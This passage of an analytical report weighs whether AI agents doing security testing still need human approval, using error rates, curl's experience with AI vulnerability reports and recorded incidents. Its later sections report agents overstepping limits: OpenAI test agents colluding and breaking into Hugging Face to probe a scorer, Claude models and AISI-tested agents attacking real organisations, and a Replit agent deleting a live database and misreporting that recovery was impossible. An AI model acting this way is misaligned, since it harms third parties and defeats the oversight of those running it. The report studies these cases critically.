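Premise 3 is true today, but the usual figures exaggerate it because they mix the cost of human testing with the cost of human oversight. For example, the Infosecurity Magazine writer complains that a conventional test takes six to ten days at consultants' rates, plus extra for the report, after a wait of up to six weeks. By the time the report arrives, a company that updates its software daily is running a different version. This is a good reason to let an AI do the testing, but we can infer very little from it about the cost of having someone supervise the AI.

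In PentestGPT's runs on one practice machine, the autonomous version took about 27 minutes and $6 in model fees per run, and its planning model made about nine decisions. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour had sat through a run and approved each decision, her time would have cost $45, over seven times the model fees, even if she never slowed the agent down. If she had only approved the target at the start and read the result at the end, she might have needed ten minutes, costing about $17.

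Requiring human approval at every step already looks excessive for a practice machine, where a mistake does no harm, but worthwhile for a live payment system. As model fees fall, companies will feel more pressure to remove the engineer. But this pressure comes from the AI's price rather than its reliability, so it would grow even if the agents stopped improving.

### Patches that passed every automatic test

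Premise 4 is partly true. The AI Cyber Challenge's no-human rule covered only the competitors, and people judged the patches afterwards, though the contest is often cited as proof that machines can work without people. Atlantis, one of the competing systems, submitted patches for 42 planted flaws after the patches had passed its own checks. The organisers inspected them manually and awarded points for 31. They didn't disclose why the other 11 earned none.

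Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem directly. They gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose repair agents and automatically checked whether the patched software still built, the crash had stopped, and the project's own tests passed. Two experts then read the patches that had passed these checks. They judged 20 of 53 from Claude Code to be wrong, and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval, a simpler agent.

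Some of these patches hid the symptom. Where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic in place. Others removed the flaw but changed what the software did. One patch meant to stop malicious archives from writing files where they shouldn't also rewrote legitimate links inside the archive. The tests didn't catch this because none of them covered that behaviour.

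The premise's defenders have a good answer to this, which is that better machine checking clearly reduces the number of errors people have to catch. Two of the more accurate contest systems reduced their share of wrong patches to between 16% and 21%. The accurate systems all used more thorough machine checks. They tried several different attacks against each patch, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model criticise the repair. One team submitted only correct patches, perhaps because it filtered them strictly, though it patched far fewer flaws than the winner.

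The claim that errors will fall to almost none is a forecast, and how likely it is depends on the kind of error. A machine can confirm that a crash has stopped by running the program again, but it can't confirm that links in an archive should stay as they were unless somebody has written that down in a test or specification. A second AI that guesses what the author wanted may help less than it seems, because two models can make the same wrong guess.

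### From "better than people" to "no oversight"

Even if all four premises came true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because "better than people" compares the AI with a person working alone. The retailer is choosing between the AI alone and the AI with a person overseeing it. Suppose the shop has twelve flaws, of which the agent finds nine and a human tester finds seven. If two of the tester's seven are among the three that the agent missed, together they find eleven. An agent could therefore beat most professionals, as one called ARTEMIS did on a university network, and still miss flaws they would find. But the person overseeing it might add nothing if people who work beside an AI mostly agree with it.

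The missing premise is that what a person adds to an action, once the machine has done its part, is worth less than it costs. This can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the chance that an action the agent proposes would be harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the person would stop, *L* the damage one would do, and *c* the cost of asking. On cost alone, the approval is worth keeping as long as

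*p × d × L > c*.

Suppose an approval costs $20, the engineer would stop half of the harmful actions, and a harmful action does $100,000 of damage. If one in every thousand actions the agent proposes is harmful, an approval prevents $50 of damage on average and is worth having. If the agent improves to one in ten thousand, an approval prevents only $5 of damage and the retailer should stop requiring it, as supporters of the endpoint argument say.

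If the same improved agent works on the live payment system, a harmful action might cost $5 million. Approval there saves $250 on average, so the retailer should keep it. Better performance removes the case for approval on one kind of action at a time, starting with those that can do the least damage. Ending oversight for every action would require *p* to fall far enough to offset the most damaging action anyone would let an agent take, and more capable agents tend to get access to more valuable systems.

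Cheap testing complicates this further because it can increase the total number of harmful errors even as each test becomes safer. A retailer that used to test twice a year might now test every night, or about 180 times as often. If the agent's rate of harmful errors per test falls to a tenth of what it was, the retailer will still suffer about 18 times as many. This strengthens the case for a supervisor who monitors the total, because one person's time is then spread over many more tests. It doesn't justify requiring approval for every action, since the cost of approvals would also multiply.

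If the retailer's agent damages the payment processor's servers, much of the harm falls on the processor and on other shops that use it. A retailer that enters only its own losses for *L* will drop its approvals too early, even if it measures everything else correctly.

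## How often AI is wrong when it writes, fixes and attacks software

The rule for keeping an approval also requires a value for *p*, the chance that an action the agent proposes would be harmful. Most published error rates measure something else, such as the share of apps with at least one flaw, of reports that a maintainer rejected, or of attacks that an agent failed to finish. A retailer that uses one of these rates as *p* will get a wrong answer from the rule, and could either keep an approval it should drop or drop one it should keep.

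### Code that AI writes

Two figures that still circulate come from studies of models that are long out of date. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs they got from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, were vulnerable. They had picked programming tasks that invite well-known flaws, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work. Tihanyi and colleagues later found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of a large set of programs that several language models had written in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make.

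A newer figure is even higher. When auditors examined 200 "vibe-coded" applications, over 90% turned out to have some security flaw. In vibe coding, people describe the software they want in plain language and an AI writes most of it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit in its survey of 142 studies on the security of vibe coding.

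AI code hasn't necessarily become twice as bad since 2021, because an application is much bigger than a test program. Suppose an app has 50 parts, and each part the AI writes has an independent 5% chance of containing a security mistake. The chance that all 50 are clean is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of these apps would contain a flaw. If a better model made mistakes in only 1% of parts, about 40% of apps would still contain one.

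The retailer might reasonably care about the 90% anyway, since an attacker may need only one way in. But the figure doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, or how apps written by people would have done in the same audit. It is also closer to an error rate for AI code that nobody competent has checked than to a measure of the AI's mistakes alone. Vibe coding is open to people with little or no programming experience, who may be unable to spot a vulnerability, and the term originally meant accepting the AI's code without much inspection. The 90% supports having some check before release, but it doesn't show that the check has to be done by a person.

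Some mistakes don't show up in counts of flawed code. Jha and colleagues note that models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Trying to install one fails harmlessly until an attacker publishes a malicious package under the invented name. The same line of code then installs the attacker's program.

Coding agents can also do damage before they finish the code. Jha and colleagues see an important change when an agent starts to run commands instead of only proposing them, because an error can then affect the developer's machine or the server that builds the software. If the agent works unattended and people see only the finished change, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone reviews it. These errors matter more for the approval rule than a vulnerability in a draft that a developer will read.

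### Fixes that AI writes

A wrong fix can be worse than a false alarm, because somebody installs it. Zhang and colleagues' experts found many wrong patches that had passed every automatic test, but those patches were for flaws that the AI Cyber Challenge's organisers had planted. A useful comparison is what happens when an AI sends fixes to people who maintain real software.

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In November 2026, his project received 45 reports of claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic uses to search important open-source software for flaws. Many of the reports included a suggested patch. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that some of these patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but that more often a person had to work through the report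 and write the fix. He doesn't say how many reports fell into each group, so we can't calculate an error rate.

One of the 45 reports presented curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended a replacement that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. If the retailer applied every such recommendation automatically, and all the others were correct, it would close five vulnerabilities and fix 36 ordinary bugs for each new hole it opened. That could be a good trade by number, but the five vulnerabilities were all of low severity and the new hole might be more serious. Stenberg's account also makes it doubtful that all the other fixes would have worked unedited.

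An automatic test might not have caught the backwards fix. The natural way to test a fix is to check that the reported behaviour has stopped. If the report mistakes correct behaviour for a flaw, the fix will pass because it has removed the correct behaviour.

For a project like curl, an AI that writes patches but leaves a maintainer to assess the reports also usually saves only the quicker part of the work. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October 2026 talk, Stenberg says that it takes hours to days to understand a report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability, and that the fix is usually quick after that.

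### Ten professionals and a university network

The most useful comparison of people and AI at penetration testing is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a large university's computer science network, and ran several AI agents on the same network. The network had about 8,000 machines and real users, and the university already scanned it monthly for known flaws. Each professional had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

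The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at once in these runs, and a triage module checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before submitting it. The researchers tested one set-up that used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout and another that used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

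They tested six existing agents too. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while still mapping the network, so these three reported nothing. The others did report findings, and adding up the individual results gives:

| Tester | Findings reported | Valid | Valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
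| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The 82% that people often quote as a settled property of AI testing comes from only 11 reports, so the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. Two of those 11 reports were false, compared with two of the professionals' 71. If the four false reports were spread at random among all 82, at least two would be among ARTEMIS's 11 about one time in twelve. This is some evidence that the better set-up was less reliable than the people, but it is thin. The evidence is much stronger for the agents as a group, since 14 of their 41 reports were false.

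ARTEMIS made one of the false reports after trying default passwords on a login page. The server returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in. But the login had failed, and the server had successfully sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen that page again and known at once that the login had failed.

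ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking formula rewards difficult and severe findings but has no deduction for false reports, which would matter to a retailer whose engineers have to check every report. Ranked by the number of valid findings, ARTEMIS would have come third, because two of the professionals had 13 each.

The agents' trouble with browsers also made them miss vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could run commands on some Windows computers through TinyPilot, a tool for controlling a machine remotely from a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, so it searched online for known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. ARTEMIS did better on an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page. The professionals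 gave up, while both ARTEMIS set-ups connected from the command line and broke in.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 set-up hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw at least once, though not with every level of hint. ARTEMIS therefore seems to have been able to carry out these attacks but not to notice the openings, often because it had found something less important on the same machine and moved on. This is encouraging for people who expect better models to close the gap, but it is also a reason to have a human tester point the agent at the right place, which is a different job from approving its actions.

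The professionals missed a lot too. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but none of them reported more than 13 valid ones, so each missed at least 36. Most of the flaws appeared in only one or two reports. Someone who hired just one of these testers would have received a report whose findings were nearly all valid but which left out most of the flaws.

The 82% also came from a supervised test. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them. The university's IT staff, who knew about the test, monitored the network and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The researchers saw no agent leave its scope. The test was also shorter than most commercial ones, which last a week or two.

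All of the models date from 2025. AISI and Irregular have found that newer ones get further in attacks, but their scores count successes, not false reports. On the same network, 97% of GPT-6 Astra's reports might be valid, or it might find twice as much and be wrong as often as the older models.

### Errors between one stage and the next

Agents can also lose track of what they are doing partway through an attack, according to the review of 111 studies that Help Net Security covered. The review examined experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to maintaining access to the system. Agents in these studies kept acting on outdated information or attributed information to the wrong machine or account. They treated plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked, as ARTEMIS did with "200 OK", and passed their errors on to other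 agents.

Small error rates compound quickly when every stage of an attack must succeed. If an agent completes each of seven stages 85% of the time, and failures are independent, it will complete the whole attack 32% of the time (0.85⁷). At 95% per stage, it would complete 70% of attacks. A modest improvement at each stage can therefore look like a sudden jump in the final score, and an agent that is fairly good at every stage can still score low on whole attacks.

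The review's 31% figure for complete attacks comes from *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that tested nine models on each stage separately and on whole attacks. The 31% was the success rate of pipelines, in which software moves the model through the stages in order. Autonomous agents failed almost entirely. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an analysis of 28 systems, found reported completion rates ranging from single digits for models with simple instructions to 40–80% for more elaborate designs. Completion rates depend so much on the target and the software around the model that no single rate applies to AI in general.

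Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks but found nothing on the university's network. The tasks were different, and the university's network was far larger and messier than anything Incalmo was built for. The retailer's network will be messy too, so laboratory results are not a reliable guide to performance there.

Many laboratory tests are also very small. Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, report that their system completed a robotics exercise in all five runs, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as about half. The agents had to map a simulated network of six machines, find the robots' control software and read a message from it. The system came with ready-made scripts for attacking that kind of software, and a person switched it from scanning to attacking. The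 test gives the retailer decent evidence that the system does the job it was designed for, but almost none about how it would perform on an unfamiliar network.

These completion rates are not the *p* in the approval rule either, because a failed attack may do no harm. The review recommends that future evaluations record how often agents lock people out of their accounts or disrupt a service, and whether they restore every file and permission they changed. The retailer needs these numbers to decide which approvals to keep.

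### What happened to curl's reports

The curl project is a useful source because Stenberg publishes his team's conclusions about the reports it receives, and because its record covers newer models than the ARTEMIS study does. The quality of the AI reports it received changed a great deal within one year.

Through 2025, people sent curl a growing number of made-up vulnerability reports written by AI. One that Stenberg cites described a flaw in a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. In January 2026 the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, and none identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). At the start of February, Stenberg ended the project's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws.

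In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, before AI reports became a problem. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

Stenberg puts the change down mainly to better tools. Ending the bounty may also have driven away the people who sent in rubbish, since he ended it to remove their incentive. But he points out that other projects saw the same change, and maintainers of several of them, including glibc and Node.js, backed him up, as Elektroniktidningen reported in *New problem*. It is unlikely that all these projects drove away their worst reporters in the same few months. This is the clearest case in the evidence of an AI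 error that was common and then nearly vanished, and anyone who cites the bad reports of 2025 as a reason for permanent oversight should take it into account.

The 2024 figure also offers a different human baseline. If about 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities before AI-written reports became common, about 85% were not, and people wrote most of those. In the ARTEMIS study, professionals were right 97% of the time, but they were selected and paid, and their reports could earn points for merely informational findings. Whether AI reports are worse than human ones depends heavily on which people wrote the human reports and on what the judge accepts as valid.

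OSS Scanner's 45 reports show how much the second of these matters. Curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining one was the backwards report described earlier. OSS Scanner had presented all 45 as vulnerabilities, and by that standard 11% were valid. Counting the ordinary bugs as valid too raises the rate to 91%. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

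A bug is a vulnerability only if somebody can use it to harm somebody else. If an absurd setting crashes a program, but only the program's owner can enter it, that is an ordinary bug. It becomes a vulnerability if a stranger can send the same setting over the internet. The code may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires understanding how people use the software. Stenberg thinks AI is still bad at this judgement, and that human reporters are too.

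Ordinary bugs made up 80% of OSS Scanner's reports, compared with an average of about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. We can't tell from this whether the AI has got worse at mistaking bugs for vulnerabilities. The 80% comes from one batch from one service, and curl had meanwhile raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted in the spring. We can say only that this error shows no sign of disappearing the way the invented reports did.

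A low valid rate can also mean that the software has few flaws left. Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 suspicious places in a program, flags 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless places. If there are 100 real flaws, it reports 90 of them along with 9 false ones, for a valid rate of 91%. If the developers fix most of the flaws and only 10 remain, the same scanner reports 9 real flaws and about 10 false ones, and its valid rate drops to 47%. Curl is among the most heavily examined programs, so a tool that has a valid rate of 11% there might do much better on the retailer's shop, which probably has more flaws left to find.

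The improvement in quality brought curl's maintainers more work. Stenberg wrote in April that reports were arriving at about double the rate of 2025, which was itself more than double the rate of earlier years. If reports have more than quadrupled and the confirmed share is about the same as in 2024, the number that turn out not to be vulnerabilities has more than quadrupled too. Different people running the same tools also report the same flaws. From 26 October 2026, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg wrote in the announcement, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), that all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

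### Two hundred findings

The retailer can estimate its own workload in the same way. Suppose it runs AI tests across all its systems and receives 200 findings, and an engineer needs two hours to dismiss each false one. If 82% of the findings are valid, engineers would spend 72 hours dismissing the 36 false ones. If 97% are valid, they would spend 12 hours dismissing 6. At 55%, the rate for ARTEMIS's GPT-5 set-up, they would spend 180 hours dismissing 90.

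This calculation supports the people who want better agents before they cut back on reviewers, but it leaves out most of the work. The engineers don't know in advance which 36 findings are false, so they have to examine all 200. If confirming a real finding also takes two hours, they will spend 400 hours whether the valid rate is 82% or 97%. A better agent saves review time only if the retailer stops checking some of the findings, for example by sending them straight to the developers and accepting that the developers will waste some time on the six false ones.

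Two hours per false finding may also be too low. Stenberg says each report takes "hours to days", so 36 false findings could easily take a working day each, or 288 hours in total. He also says that better reports take longer to assess, which makes sense because a subtle misreading of the code is harder to spot than an invented function. If the retailer's agent improved from 82% to 91% but each false finding took four hours to dismiss instead of two, the engineers would still spend 72 hours on false findings.

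Review time also changes which agent is cheaper. The $18 an hour and 82% accuracy often quoted for ARTEMIS come from different set-ups. The $18 set-up was right 55% of the time. The set-up that was right 82% of the time cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper set-up cost about $182 and produced six valid findings, or $30 each, while the other cost $590 and produced nine, or $66 each.

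If an engineer spends two hours on each false report, at $60 an hour, the cheap set-up's five false reports bring its total cost to $782, or about $130 for each valid finding. The expensive set-up's two false reports bring its total to $830, or about $92 for each valid finding, so the cheap set-up costs more per valid finding. The samples are tiny and the two hours are a guess, but the pattern should hold whenever people cost much more than computing. A company that compares agents on model fees alone will tend to buy the one that creates the most work for its reviewers.

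### What a working exploit proves

The obvious way to cut this work is to make the agent prove each finding before anyone reads it. If the agent claims that one customer can open another's order history, a separate program can log in as the first customer and try. If the order history appears, the flaw is real. Stenberg says that building a demonstration of a flaw used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work, but "now it's just a prompt or two". Such demonstrations may well be part of why invented reports have disappeared, because nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a function that doesn't exist.

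But confirmation works only on what the agent has already flagged, and it can add to the misses. Suppose the retailer's systems contain 50 real flaws. The agent flags 50 possible flaws, of which 30 are real and 20 are mistakes. The confirming program rejects all 20 mistakes, but it also fails to demonstrate six of the real flaws, perhaps because they need a particular sequence of orders or a busy server. The valid rate rises from 60% to 100%, while misses rise from 20 to 26. The retailer could avoid this by keeping the undemonstrated findings in a separate list, but then somebody has to read it.

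The program also has to check for the right thing. ARTEMIS already had a module that checked whether findings were reproducible, but it did not catch the false login. Sending the same password again would have produced the same "200 OK". A better check would have tried to open a page that only a logged-in user can see. The 111-study review likewise recommends that something other than the model that took an action judge the result.

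Even a perfect demonstration can't prove that a bug matters for security. OSS Scanner included demonstrations in its reports to curl, but 36 of the 45 reports turned out to describe ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Automatic confirmation therefore works well against false positives in which the flaw doesn't exist, but much less well against those in which the AI has misjudged what an attacker could do. The maintainers had to make that judgement themselves, and it was partly a decision about what the project should promise its users.

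Missed vulnerabilities are harder to measure, but in a program as closely watched as curl we can at least see when one tool finds what another missed. Anthropic's Mythos model found one vulnerability in curl in May 2026. The next month's release had 18 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". AISLE then ran its own system. By the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from it, and six of its findings received CVE numbers, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

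Fort works for AISLE, so we should expect his account to favor the company. But the curl project has to accept a flaw before publishing it, and Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found in curl. He also credits the "team of skilled humans" behind the tool. We can't tell how many of the flaws AISLE's system would have found without those people, or whether Mythos would have found the same ones if equally skilled people had directed it.

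In November, OSS Scanner found the five further vulnerabilities. Some may have been new, since developers add flaws as they change the code. Even so, an empty list from two leading AI tools did not mean that curl had no vulnerabilities in August, and curl's maintainers had other people and tools to look for them. If the retailer gets an empty list from the only agent it runs, an attacker may be the first to find any remaining flaws.

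## Security tests in which AI agents left their authorised scope

A false report takes the retailer's engineers a few hours to check, but an unauthorised action can harm somebody who never agreed to the test. If the agent testing the shop moved into the payment processor's network and copied a file of card numbers, the processor would have to investigate the intrusion and warn perhaps thousands of cardholders, even though its agreements with the retailer allowed none of this.

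The valid rate doesn't show such a problem. If the agent reports that it could read the processor's card file, the finding is true, so it raises the valid rate. Reviewing the report carefully doesn't help much either, because the agent has already done the harm by then. People can help by setting a limit beforehand or stopping the run in time.

In 2026 several organisations published accounts of AI agents that attacked outsiders during security tests. AI developers or a government institute ran these tests to measure how well a model could attack, and they had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. The retailer can use the accounts to see which kinds of supervision failed, but not to estimate how often its own agent would leave its scope.

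### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code in 41 places on Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

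OpenAI let two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined anyway.

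Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check their logs for cheating. The agents may therefore have attacked a company to get round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

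People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July.
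- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on warning signs. The failure to act matters more for the question of oversight, because on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the alarm worked and people investigated but made the wrong decision.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert. That was nine days after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, even if the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said (quoted in Fortune,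 2026).

OpenAI has since added separate layers of network restrictions and expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it made this claim after studying the incident, and the claim is less reassuring because the June alert had come much earlier than that. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change.

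In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

### The three organisations Anthropic's models broke into

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

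The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. The models behaved differently once they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four runs. In each one, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
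- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Early in the run, its reasoning had called this "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

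Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but we can't treat that rate as the chance that Claude will leave its scope. To estimate that chance, we would need to know how many runs had both an open route to the internet and a task that gave the model a reason to use it, and Anthropic doesn't give that number.

Nobody was monitoring these runs as they happened. Anthropic says real-time monitoring, or a proper check of every internet connection beforehand, could have exposed the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly listed the systems in scope. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It has promised to monitor test records continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly.

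Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped on its own, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The warning is justified, since the model had already broken in before it stopped.

### AISI's 122 runs

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, between 25 and 28 July, agents that AISI was testing took actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one security challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

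In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on "human vigilance".

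Ten runs in 122 is 8%, and several test conditions pushed this figure up. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without leaving the intended task, though agents also misbehaved in runs without it. The instructions listed the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models. But they didn't explain what the agents were allowed to use the internet for.

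The rate differed widely between models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI used Mythos 5 (about 21% of them), one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol, and none were among the 44 that used the other five models. The 21% is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent of one another. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

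AISI responded much faster than OpenAI. Its security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring of the test itself for actions outside its scope. AISI is now adding such monitoring, along with finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It will also require staff to justify giving an agent any internet access.

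### An agent that asked for permission

In September, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet, so the agents couldn't reach anyone real. AISI again switched the filters off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Even after AISI changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed the attack.

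Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. L2 on Ghanem's scale requires this kind of request, but nobody was there to consider it. If the retailer's engineer approves requests without reading them, her approval will provide about as much oversight as the automated reply did.

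The 29.2% isn't a rate for real use either. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. This could make the figure too high or too low, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better if it thinks somebody is testing it.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be accurate, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to go wrong. But the 0% figure alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of what Astra might do in AISI's test. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that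 an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Two cases with somebody watching

Nobody was watching the agent closely in most of these incidents, but a case from July 2025 suggests that closer supervision might not have prevented them. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change without his permission, and the agent deleted his live database anyway.

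This wasn't a security test, but the agent did exceed its authority. Lemkin was working with it daily and had given it a clear instruction, but it could still delete the database, and could do so faster than he could object. He recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Replit changed what the agent could do rather than telling users to watch it more carefully.

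No agent left its scope in the university test of ARTEMIS, which a researcher supervised throughout. But only five of the agent set-ups did substantial work, which is a small sample. Even if each of those five had a one in five chance of leaving its scope, all five would stay within it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The models were also older and probably less able to reach systems outside their scope.

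It also helped that the university's IT staff knew about the test and were watching it as defenders, whereas Hugging Face's staff had to work out for themselves who was attacking them.

### More people or better isolation?

One could read this evidence as an argument for better engineering. A closed internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's without human monitoring, and restricted permissions would have protected Lemkin's database. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. People also caused many of the problems by leaving connections open, writing faulty instructions and deciding to let a suspicious run continue, so adding more people would not obviously prevent them.

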